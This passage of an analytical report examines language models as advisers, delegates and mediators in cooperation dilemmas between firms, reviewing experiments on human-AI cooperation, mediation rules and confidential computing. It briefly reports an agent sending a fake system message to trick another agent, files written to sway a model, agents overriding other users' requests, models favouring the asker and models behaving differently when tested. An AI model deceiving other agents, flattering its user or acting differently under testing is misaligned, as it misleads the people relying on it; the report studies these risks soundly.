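The paper gives larger percentages, 29% and 21%, because it divides each difference by the lower figure. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4.4 tokens or hours.

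Participants expected less effort from the others, 9.41 hours instead of 11.38, and reduced their own by a similar amount. This was sensible given what they expected, since effort above the group's minimum is wasted. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that effort would rise, because a good adviser should point out that everyone gains if the whole group works hard. In the public goods game, participants' expectations about what others would give barely changed, but their estimate of the contribution others would consider appropriate fell from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

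Whether this pessimism was justified depends on which model the others consulted. Atella-Suri and Kube presented each game 100 times to each of two models. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs and making no effort in 81. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54 runs and nothing in 43, and it recommended full effort in 95. Participants who knew only that others might use "AI" could not tell which advice those others would get.

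The experiment can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of unequal rules. The participants who contributed less were also under a ban that didn't apply to others, and some may have resented it. Still, about three quarters of participants in both conditions were conditional cooperators, meaning they matched what others did, although those in the second condition responded a little less strongly to others' contributions. If Firm B's staff are like them, they will still respond to records they can see arriving.

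In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave one player in each pair a chatbot and told the other player about it. The pairs played either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenters multiply and the other decides how much to return. Overall cooperation didn't change significantly in either game. But players without the chatbot saw their assisted counterparts as colder and more competitive, and in the trust game they expected less cooperation from them. Only 188 people played the prisoner's dilemma, split between two conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall of ten percentage points and is weak evidence against the decline that Atella-Suri and Kube found.

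### When the model decides

Letting a model decide changes the situation more than asking it for advice, because the other player then faces the model's choice. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. That player was a real person who received the payoff, so anyone who exploited the model took money from a human.

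When the experiment disclosed the use of ChatGPT, participants made two choices in each game, one for a partner who made their own decision and one for a partner whose decision ChatGPT made. The figures below are percentages of participants.

| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 57 | 49 |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 77 | 70 |
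| Trust the partner in the trust game | 73 | 62 |
| Make the most common choice in a coordination game | 69 | 60 |

Average expected payoffs fell by 6%, with the smallest loss in the prisoner's dilemma (3%) and the largest in the ultimatum game (10%). The version published in 2025 reports the same declines in cooperation, trust and coordination. Neither prior experience with ChatGPT nor adjusting it to the personality of the person it acted for reduced the loss. The adjustment used seven questions, such as whether the person preferred fairness or efficiency.

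This loss disappeared when participants didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. On an index of cooperative behaviour across all five games, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for choices towards a known human and 0.65 for choices towards ChatGPT. They cooperated this much even though they expected other people to delegate. People delegated 42% of decisions when delegation was hidden and 38% when it was open.

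The effect of disclosure may be smaller outside this experiment. Participants in the undisclosed condition made one choice that applied to both possible partners, while those in the disclosed condition made a separate choice for each. Making two choices side by side invites people to treat the partners differently, and someone who meets only a model has no such cue.

People could cooperate less with a model because they distrust it or because they feel freer to exploit it. Deroy (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, reports nine experiments that support the second explanation, because participants expected AI partners to cooperate but still cooperated less with them than with humans. Exploitation can't fully explain Dvorak and colleagues' results, though. Nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator in a stag hunt, so the fall from 77% to 70% in that game suggests that people doubted ChatGPT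 would cooperate. That doubt may depend on how warm the model seems. In an experiment with 400 US residents, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, found that people trusted AI agents less than humans, especially when the agents seemed cold.

Firm A's remedy depends on what Firm B expects the model to do. If Firm B doubts that the model will share, a clear commitment to share could help. If Firm B expects the model to share and plans to take advantage of it, Firm A needs a delegate that visibly stops sharing when Firm B does.

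### Advisers, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving people help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups of three traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player offered a trade and the other two decided whether to accept. Each of the 81 groups played three games, one with each kind of help. The adviser suggested a move that the player could change, the coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the delegate made a move that the player could not veto. Players could also ignore the model on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others had used it.

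| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it again (%) | 44 | 15 | 19 |
| Players who used it for at least one offer (%) | 72 | 62 | 65 |
| Change in the group's gains (points) | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The third row measures gains as a percentage of the most that a group could have earned. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI reached 53.7%. People preferred the adviser, but only the delegate seemed to improve results, and the evidence for that is weak. The p-value was .033 before Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons and .10 afterwards. The estimated gain of 8.4 points is also probably too high. It would put groups with the delegate above the 59.5% that all-AI groups reached in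 simulations, even though AI offers led to fewer than half of the accepted trades in the delegate games.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that players with an adviser or coach changed or ignored good suggestions, while the delegate's offers went straight to the other players. But the AI-assisted offers that led to trades were almost as valuable with the adviser as with the delegate, and they made up about half of the accepted trades in both cases. Most of the difference came from the offers that players made without AI, which were better in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved everyone's trading. Players may also have handed the harder turns to the delegate and kept the easier ones.

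The time limit may also have put the adviser at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the model took about 11 seconds to respond, so they had little time to weigh its suggestion. A manager with a week to decide about incident records is in a better position to use an adviser.

The chip game also lacks the central problem of a social dilemma. A trade happens only if both sides accept it, so a delegate aiming to earn more for its principal has to offer something the other side wants. In a one-off exchange of incident records, a delegate with the same aim would withhold its principal's records. The experiment is better evidence about what people are willing to use, and they clearly preferred an adviser to a delegate.

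### Why the experiments disagree

The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Several recent experiments seem to contradict it. *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025) reports high cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, especially when people could communicate with the model or had just played with a human. This shows that people don't think it acceptable to exploit a language model, but they may cooperate even more with other people.

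*Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) is a more direct challenge. In ten rounds of a public goods game, three people played with a scripted fourth player that the researchers labelled either human or AI. The label changed contributions by about 1 token out of 100, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 4 tokens. On the same scale, Atella-Suri and Kube measured a fall of about 11 tokens.

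However, participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done. It made no reliable difference whether that player always gave everything, matched the others or gave nothing, and people who didn't react to its behaviour had little reason to react to its label. Each contribution also benefited two other humans, whichever label the fourth player had. Mutzner and colleagues point to other research in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Their result is therefore good evidence that one AI member needn't weaken a group's habit of cooperating, but it is weak evidence about how two firms would behave if they could see each other's choices.

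The best evidence on pairs comes from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another person, with an 80% chance of another round. Without conversation, participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A free-form chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with a human partner, although the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

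One conversation may have been enough because the model was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so later conversations were seldom needed to restore cooperation. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection. With a chat before every round, unconditional cooperation was the strategy that best described 40% of participants playing with the model and 15% of those playing with a human. Because defections were rare, these estimates can't show how people would have responded to one. Firm B should therefore keep checking what Firm A's delegate sends, however reliable the delegate has been.

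Differences in communication best explain the conflicting results. Cooperation fell in the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues and by Atella-Suri and Kube, where participants couldn't talk to their partners. Repeated play alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an older repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which bots drew more cooperation than humans did, but lost that advantage once participants knew they were bots. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Crandall and colleagues in which letting a machine send scripted messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, raising it to the level between humans.

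Anwar and Georgalos can't show from their data that conversation removes the machine penalty. None of their participants played a human without chatting, so there may have been no penalty to remove. What the model says and does in the conversation also seems to matter. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Rahwan and Hu (2024) let 1,152 participants communicate with models that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair models drew as much cooperation as human partners did.

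Uncertainty about AI use lowered cooperation in Bonn but not in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. Chance is a plausible reason, since the effect in Bonn could be close to zero. Other plausible reasons are the unequal ban in Bonn and the number of people who might be using AI, which was up to three in Bonn but only one in the other experiment's pairs. People's views of AI may also have changed in the years between the experiments. Communication can't explain the difference, since neither experiment allowed it.

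### Telling a partner about the model

Dvorak and colleagues found that cooperation fell only when participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding. Taken alone, this seems to be a reason to conceal ChatGPT's role, but they studied one-shot games between strangers, who had no chance to discover the truth later and respond to it.

We can use the two firms' payoffs to estimate how likely discovery must be for secrecy to be worse than disclosure. Suppose that disclosure makes Firm B 8 percentage points less likely to share in the first quarter, and that a bad first quarter ends the cooperation for good. If Firm B doesn't share, Firm A gets −2 instead of the total of 15 it could expect from cooperation with an 80% chance of another quarter each time. Disclosure therefore lowers Firm A's expected total by 0.08 × 17, or about 1.4. If Firm A instead hides the model, and Firm B finds out after the first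 quarter and stops sharing, Firm A loses the 12 it could have expected from later quarters. Secrecy is the worse choice if the chance of this is above about 11%, and the threshold would be lower under less pessimistic assumptions about disclosure.

Secrecy may not even prevent the initial drop in cooperation. In Bonn, the mere possibility that others were using AI reduced cooperation, and a firm can hardly assure its partners in 2026 that nobody on its staff has consulted a chatbot. Firm B also has a legitimate interest in knowing whether its incident records will end up in a model.

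If Firm A says only that it "uses AI", Firm B would be in the position of the Bonn participants, who knew that a model might be involved but not what it would recommend. Firm A would do better to say whether the model advises or decides, whose interests it serves, and what Firm A will do if Firm B shares or withholds. Firm A should then talk this through with Firm B before the first exchange. If the model decides, Firm B could question it directly, as Anwar and Georgalos's participants did. If it only advises, the manager should have the conversation, though none of these experiments tested whether that works as well. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest that shared prompts or equal access to the same tools might also reduce the uncertainty, but they have not tested either.

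## Using a model as a mediator between organizations

"Mediation" can mean three different services. A rule-based mediator chooses on behalf of every party that delegates its choice, following a rule that all of them have seen. A facilitator helps the parties talk and leaves the choice to them. A confidential intermediary examines both sides' secrets and reveals only a verdict, such as whether two sets of records describe the same attacker. A language model could help with each, but the case for using one differs greatly among the three.

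### Handing the choice to a rule

Suppose the two firms meet once, with the original payoffs, and each can share, withhold or delegate to a mediator. Under its published rule, the mediator shares for both firms if both delegate, and withholds for the delegating firm if only one does. The table gives Firm A's payoff.

| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | 3 | −2 | −2 |
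| **Firm A withholds** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 5 | 0 | 3 |

If Firm B shares or withholds on its own, the mediator withholds for Firm A, so delegating pays the same as withholding. If Firm B delegates, Firm A gets 3 by delegating too but 0 by withholding, because in that case the mediator withholds for Firm B. Delegating therefore never pays less than withholding, and it always pays more than sharing. Even a firm that cares only about its own money and doesn't trust the other firm can safely delegate.

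It is still an equilibrium for both firms to withhold, since a firm that is sure the other will withhold gets 0 whether it delegates or withholds. Even a small cost of delegating, such as a lawyer's fee, could then keep both firms out. If delegating costs 0.3, Firm A should do it only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Firm B will too.

The protection depends on what the mediator does when only one firm delegates. In one of their sample prompts, Tewolde and colleagues describe a mediator that cooperates even when only one player has delegated. If Firm A delegated to that mediator and Firm B withheld, Firm A would get −2 and Firm B would get 5. Firm B would get only 3 by delegating too, so the firms would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

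With more firms, a clearing house must also choose how many have to delegate before the mediator cooperates. Suppose that in the four-player public goods game, the mediator contributes all 20 tokens for each delegator only if all four delegate. No firm gains by refusing, because a refusal leaves everyone with 20 instead of 32, but one absent or confused firm stops the scheme. If three delegators are enough, the scheme survives one refusal and the three delegators get 24 each. But the fourth firm then gets 44 by refusing and 32 by joining, so it has an incentive to free-ride.

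A short program could hold both firms' files and release them only when both have arrived, so none of this needs a language model. A model could help draft the rule, which in a real agreement has to define what counts as an incident and how soon a firm must report it. It could also check whether a file meets the rule, which the short program can't do. If Firm B can send an empty file without penalty while Firm A sends a real one, B gets 5 and A gets −2, so the firms still face the same dilemma when deciding what to send.

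A model that makes some mistakes can still give the firms a reason to send real records. Suppose the mediator cancels the exchange whenever the model rejects a file, leaving both firms with 0, and let q be the chance that the model rejects a worthless file. If Firm A sends real records, Firm B can expect 5(1 − q) from sending a worthless file and 3 from sending a real one, so real records are the better choice when q is above 40%. If the model also wrongly rejects 10% of real files, the threshold rises to 46%. Both thresholds apply only if Firm B gets a single attempt. A model that catches 60% of worthless files would pass at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, so the mediator should limit resubmissions. A file can also contain text written to sway the model, so the firms should test the model on such files before using it.

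### Mediators and contracts among models

Tewolde and colleagues tested this kind of mediation on the six players from their one-shot games, alongside other ways of changing a game so that players gain from cooperating. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2, so each wants to name a number just below the other's. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

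For mediation, each player proposed a rule stating what the mediator would do for each possible number of players who delegated to it. The players then voted for all the rules they approved of, and the program adopted the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. Each player then chose whether to delegate. Players proposed and voted on contracts in the same way, but a contract attached a payment to each action and took effect only if every player signed it.

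The researchers compared these with repetition, as in the repeated games described earlier, and with two versions of reputation. In both versions, partners change every round and each player sees the new partner's recent record. The second version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the players achieved. Zero is what they get if everyone defects, and 100 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games follow from the published average payoffs.

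| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
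| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts seem to work better than mediation, but nearly all of the difference comes from the public goods game. Over the other three games, mediation averages 77% and contracts 78%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and under a rule that requires all three players to delegate, one refusal prevents cooperation. These results give two firms no reason to prefer a contract over mediation.

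Some of the proposed rules were also bad. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o's proposals were among those likely to fail. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it. A firm can check a rule this simple by writing out a table like the one for Firm A, so it doesn't need to rely on a vote.

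Contracts carry a different risk: the payments can divide the gain very unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The margins of error are wide, so a few lopsided contracts could account for both figures. A firm should still work out its own payoff before it lets a model sign a contract.

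The poor results for reputation matter to an industry considering publishing a register of which firms share. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with those who had no record. They also did worse when given more information about the past. People may respond better than the models to such a register, since Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity.

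The last column of the table comes from the evolutionary calculation described earlier, which makes the higher-earning models more common. Under mediation, the calculation removes the players that don't delegate. GPT-4o achieved 24% of the possible gain under mediation, compared with 85% to 87% for Claude and the two versions of Gemini. As GPT-4o becomes rarer, the remaining players meet mostly delegators, and the average rises to 100%. Cooperation under a good rule therefore doesn't depend on goodwill, and pressure to earn more strengthens it. But the calculation reuses the payoffs from games the models had already played, so it doesn't show what would happen if models learned or new players looked for loopholes.

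Each combination was run only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one pairing. All the players were models, the prompt stated every payoff, and the program enforced every rule and payment perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that models can propose and use a mediation rule. It didn't test a model's judgement as a mediator, because the mediator was a line of code.

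### Two firms facing a stronger rival

A mediator can also pass on part of the data instead of all or none. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies two retailers that each hold part of the information needed to predict what a customer wants. A retailer that offers the wrong product earns nothing, and those that offer the right one have an equal chance of making the sale. The retailers may also face a much larger rival that always knows the right product. The two retailers give their data to a mediator, which decides what each of them learns.

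If both retailers learn everything, each makes a third of the sales when the rival is present and half when it isn't. Full sharing is therefore the best scheme for the pair, and acceptable to both, if neither would make more than that share without it. This result assumes that their combined data is enough to identify what every customer wants.

For example, suppose one retailer knows only whether a customer is young or old, and the other knows only whether the customer lives in the city or the country.

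| Customers | Product they want | Share, even case (%) | Share, uneven case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | X | 60 | 62 |
| Young, country | Y | 18 | 28 |
| Old, city | Y | 18 | 8 |
| Old, country | X | 4 | 2 |

If the retailers don't share what they know, the one that knows customers' ages does best to offer X to the young and Y to the old, and the one that knows locations does best to offer X in the city and Y in the country. In the even case, each retailer splits the young city customers, who are 60% of the total, with the other retailer and the rival, and splits another 18% with the rival alone. Each therefore gets 60/3 + 18/2 = 29% of all sales. Full sharing raises this to 33.3% each, mostly by taking sales from the rival.

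In the uneven case, the stronger retailer, which knows locations, makes 34.7% of sales without sharing, so full sharing would cost it money. The best scheme gives it all the data. For each customer, the scheme gives the weaker retailer the right answer with 73% probability, and otherwise only the best guess from the weaker retailer's own data. The weaker retailer's share of sales rises from 24.7% to 30.7%, while the stronger one's stays at 34.7%. The stronger retailer has no reason to refuse but gains nothing, so in practice it would probably want a payment.

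Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that a strong rival may not push smaller firms to share more data when the combined data still leave some doubt about what customers want. Suppose the data show that 70% of a group want X and 30% want Y. With the rival present, the two retailers would together make 50% of sales if one offered X and the other Y. But the one offering Y would make only 15%, and could make 23.3% by switching to X. Both therefore offer X and make 46.7% together. Better information can lead both firms to target the same customers, and in some cases the best scheme against a strong rival is to share nothing.

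This model suits customer data better than incident records, because a firm that blocks an attack doesn't take a sale from the other firm. It also assumes that the firms report truthfully. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz defend this assumption by pointing out that a cloud provider acting as mediator may already hold the real data, and that a firm would eventually notice if the recommendations kept failing. They leave aside the legal limits on sharing data between rivals. Their mediator is again a short algorithm that needs no language model.

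### Helping the parties talk

A facilitator doesn't change the payoffs, which is why Tewolde and colleagues leave non-binding talk out of their mechanisms. But people often cooperate more after talking, as the experiments in the previous section showed. A facilitator can also help firms in a stag hunt agree to share, or find a partial exchange that suits both, such as sending only the technical traces of attacks.

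*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did. It may also have helped people find a better agreement in disputes where both sides could gain from one, but that advantage was only marginally significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can calm a dispute than that it can improve the outcome. The experiment didn't compare the model with experienced professional mediators.

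A model can also prepare the parties before they meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each side and writes a report for the human mediator. The system is meant to complement human mediators, and the paper compares it with one in preparing people for a conflict between roommates. Private interviews could be a good way to learn the two firms' costs and benefits, which determine which game they are in. But each firm has a reason to exaggerate what sharing would cost it, and the model would have no easy way to check.

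Simulation is a cheap way to rehearse a mediation. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had models play both the mediators and the parties in 330 civil disputes from a Chinese court database. The simulated mediator hears each side's position, uses the established facts to propose a solution with its legal basis, and then leads the bargaining over it. Legal experts compared simulated and human mediation in 20 disputes and rated them equal on most of 18 aspects. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the human mediation in five disputes and the simulation in two, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

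These ratings indicate that the simulations look realistic, not that real parties would accept the results. The study measures satisfaction separately from acceptance, since a party may accept a settlement and still be unhappy with it. Firms should measure both, because a partner that feels cheated may send poor records later. They can also test a facilitator for bias as they would test an adviser, by swapping the firms' names in the same dispute.

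### Judging a secret without revealing it

Suppose Firm A has found a way to detect a new kind of attack and wants Firm B to pay for it. Firm B won't pay before seeing the method, but once it has seen it, it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. A program can inspect the method for Firm B and delete its copy if the deal fails, whereas a human expert would remember it.

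Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose letting AI agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which is a cryptographic proof of which program is running. The exchange has four steps:

1. Firm A gives its agent the secret, and Firm B gives its own agent a maximum price.
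2. Inside the protected area, Firm A's agent shows the secret to Firm B's agent, and the two bargain over the price.
3. If both agents accept, the program releases the secret to Firm B and the payment to Firm A.
4. If either agent refuses, the program deletes everything.

Suppose the method is worth 100 with Firm B's investment, but 40 if Firm A keeps it to itself. Without protection, Firm A reveals nothing, so it gets 40 and Firm B gets 0. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents in the protected exchange split the extra 60 equally, so Firm A gets 70 and Firm B gets 30. The maximum price limits Firm B's loss if its agent overvalues the secret, and Firm A's agent can reject offers that are too low.

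The hardware is not perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, a theoretical study of agents that can commit to forgetting, cite attacks that work out secrets from a program's timing or its use of memory. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability p of detection, and detection costs each provider C, stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret's value is at most

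k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, a single provider can protect a secret worth up to $1 million. If a theft requires three providers, the limit rises to $21 million. The formula treats the chances of detection as independent, so a flaw common to all the providers' hardware could make the real limit much lower.

Even if the hardware is secure, the agents have to behave sensibly inside it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer a buyer's question about an invention. Another model scored each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). The table shows the average score of 500 answers for each version of the prompt.

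| Information in the prompt | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure hardware | 0.30 |
| Secure hardware, no proof available | 0.45 |
| Secure hardware, proof valid | 0.47 |
| Secure hardware, proof failed | 0.09 |

A claim of security without proof raised disclosure almost as much as a claim with a valid proof, so a dishonest buyer could get many of these agents to disclose more just by claiming to be secure. A failed proof reduced disclosure in all ten models. The effect of a valid proof varied widely across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16.

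Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety. However, the models weren't running in secure hardware and the proofs weren't real, so those that stayed guarded were not necessarily wrong. Either way, it is safer for firms to check the attestation with ordinary software before they load any secrets, and then tell each agent exactly what it may disclose.

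The verdict can also leak information. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) points out that a model in secure hardware may still repeat a secret in its output. It proposes training the model not to do this and adding a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. A simpler safeguard, from *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), is to allow only a few fixed outputs, such as "first" or "second". One answer of this kind reveals very little, but 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so the firms should also limit the number of questions.

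If the question only requires comparing two numbers, established cryptographic methods can answer it without a model. A model becomes useful when the question requires interpreting the material, such as deciding whether two differently worded reports describe the same attack. The same paper acknowledges that current systems only partly meet the requirements for a trusted model of this kind.

The two firms could guard against empty files by using a confidential intermediary, a model in secure hardware that checks both firms' records and can output only "release" or "delete". No third party would need a readable copy, and neither firm would receive the other's records if the exchange failed. But the hardware can't control how a firm uses the records it receives, so the firms would still need a contract covering that use.

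## Deciding whether a model should advise on or settle a sharing decision

A confidential intermediary can check that both firms' files are real, but Firm A must still decide whether to take part. To decide, it needs to know the four payoffs, how likely another quarter is (δ), and how likely Firm B is to reciprocate.

### Solving the two firms' decision

Let p be the chance that Firm B plays grim trigger rather than always withholding. Firm A can share in the first quarter and stop for good if Firm B withholds, or it can withhold from the start.

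The first section compared these two plans for p = 1/2. With the same totals but any value of p, sharing first is at least as good when

3p/(1 − δ) − 2(1 − p) ≥ 5p

which simplifies to

p ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(3δ)

The last two columns of the table show what Firm A can expect if it thinks both types of partner are equally likely.

| δ | Expected quarters | Sharing first pays when p is at least | Total from sharing first, p = 1/2 | Total from withholding, p = 1/2 |
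|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1/6 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | Never | 1.1 | 2.5 |

An adviser that ignores the horizon gives the same advice in all three rows. If it always recommends withholding, Firm A loses 4 in the first row. If it always recommends sharing, Firm A loses 0.5 in the second row and 1.4 in the third.

The help Firm A needs also depends on δ. At δ = 0.8, a rough forecast of Firm B's behaviour is enough. At δ = 0.5, the choice depends on the forecast. At δ = 0.3, sharing is not worthwhile whatever the forecast. To make it worthwhile, the firms would have to commit to a longer relationship or sign a contract with a penalty of more than 2 for withholding.

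Slow detection makes sharing less attractive. If each firm needs an extra quarter to notice that the other has withheld, a firm that withholds collects 5 twice, and a firm that shares with a withholder loses 2 twice. The threshold at δ = 0.8 then rises from 1/6 to 3/8, and at δ = 0.5 sharing is never the better choice.

### The case for using a model

Once Firm A has supplied its estimates, a model can fill in such a table and suggest alternatives within a minute. One alternative is for the firms to exchange a tenth of their records in the first quarter and all of them afterwards. At δ = 0.5, this lowers the minimum p at which sharing is worthwhile from 67% to 7%, because Firm A risks only 0.2 to find out what kind of partner it has.

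Firm A's staff still have to guess p, δ and the costs, which is harder than the arithmetic, and a neat table can make their guesses look like facts. But the table also shows which guesses matter, and anyone with a calculator can check it. The 7% for the small start, for example, should be checked because it assumes that Firm B either reciprocates or withholds from the beginning. A cunning partner could share in the small exchange and withhold in the first full one.

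A model also doesn't work for either firm, whereas a consultant may hope for more work from whoever is paying. But a model can still favor one firm, because models tend to side with the person asking, and the firm that writes the prompt chooses which facts to include. The two firms can remove most of that bias by agreeing on one description of the facts, with neutral names, and reading the same answer. They can do less about the developer's commercial interests, though they can choose a developer with no stake in their industry.

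Mutual suspicion can block an exchange that both firms want, for example if each fears that proposing it would look weak. A model that serves both firms could make the proposal for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for using one agent for everyone. In the study, frontier models did everyday tasks with simulated users, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. Some of the separate agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

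A food order involves much less conflict than an exchange between rivals, and Firm A's suspicion may be correct. If Firm B always withholds, the stalemate saves Firm A from a loss of 2, so letting a model's reassurance end it would be a mistake. A better solution is a mediation rule under which delegating never leaves a firm worse off than withholding, because it protects Firm A even if its suspicion is right. The model is useful for drafting that rule.

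The best argument for a model is that a firm can test it before relying on it, for example by asking it the same question 500 times with the names changed, which no consultant would agree to. Za and colleagues also found that a model's answers to 5 to 10 calibration scenarios predicted some of its behaviour in held-out scenarios. Their method explained about half of the variation on average (R² = 0.51), but its typical error was still about 70% of the error from always guessing the average.

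That is too inaccurate to rely on for a single important decision. Tests in the wrong setting can also mislead. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* points out that a model may be harmless in a chat window but dangerous when it sets prices repeatedly. A firm can avoid most of this problem by testing the model on the decision the firm faces, in the role the model will have. Even then, a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

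### The case against

Cooperation rates have changed by 20 percentage points or more between neighbouring versions of a model, so a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. Firm A can ask its supplier for a fixed version, but the developer may retire it during the relationship. Firms cope with staff turnover by writing things down, and the same remedy works here. If a contract states when each firm shares, when it may stop and how sharing resumes, the strategy stays the same even if a new model gives better or worse advice.

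Wording is harder to deal with. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be rational pushed some models' choices in opposite directions, so a phrase that helps with one model could do harm with another. A rewording test finds many of these problems. Human advisers are also swayed by wording, but they will probably notice if someone asks the same question twice in one afternoon. A model can't notice the repetition in a fresh conversation, so a manager who wants to withhold can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives a convenient answer. Firm A should therefore keep every prompt and answer, including unused ones.

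A model may also need information that Firm A wouldn't tell Firm B, such as how soon Firm A expects to leave the scheme. Firm A could keep this private by running a small model on its own computers, but small models have often been less reliable. If Firm A only wants advice, it can mostly avoid the problem, because the calculation above uses four payoffs plus p and δ, not names or incident records.

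A delegate is more exposed to deception because it reads messages from the other side. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a Gemini agent that wanted another agent's place in a queue for computing time. It sent a fake system message saying the simulation had ended and the other agent must cancel its jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognized the trick, but if Firm A's delegate falls for even one, Firm B may obtain records that Firm A can't take back.

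Firm A can dismiss a manager or sue a consultant, but it can't do either to a model. A manager who follows the model's advice can still be held accountable, and the judges in Leib and colleagues' experiment held people more responsible for following a model than for following a person. But that accountability means little if the manager couldn't have spotted a mistake. It is safer for a named person to write down an answer before reading the model's, and to explain any change of mind.

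These objections are much more serious for a delegate than for an adviser. A person can check an adviser's table, leave out the secrets and ignore a strange answer, but a delegate may already have sent the records by the time anyone notices its mistake.

### When both firms ask the same model

Two firms in one industry may well use the same model, since there are only a few leading ones. Even if it gives both the same advice, their decisions are not linked, so neither firm can count on the other to make the same choice.

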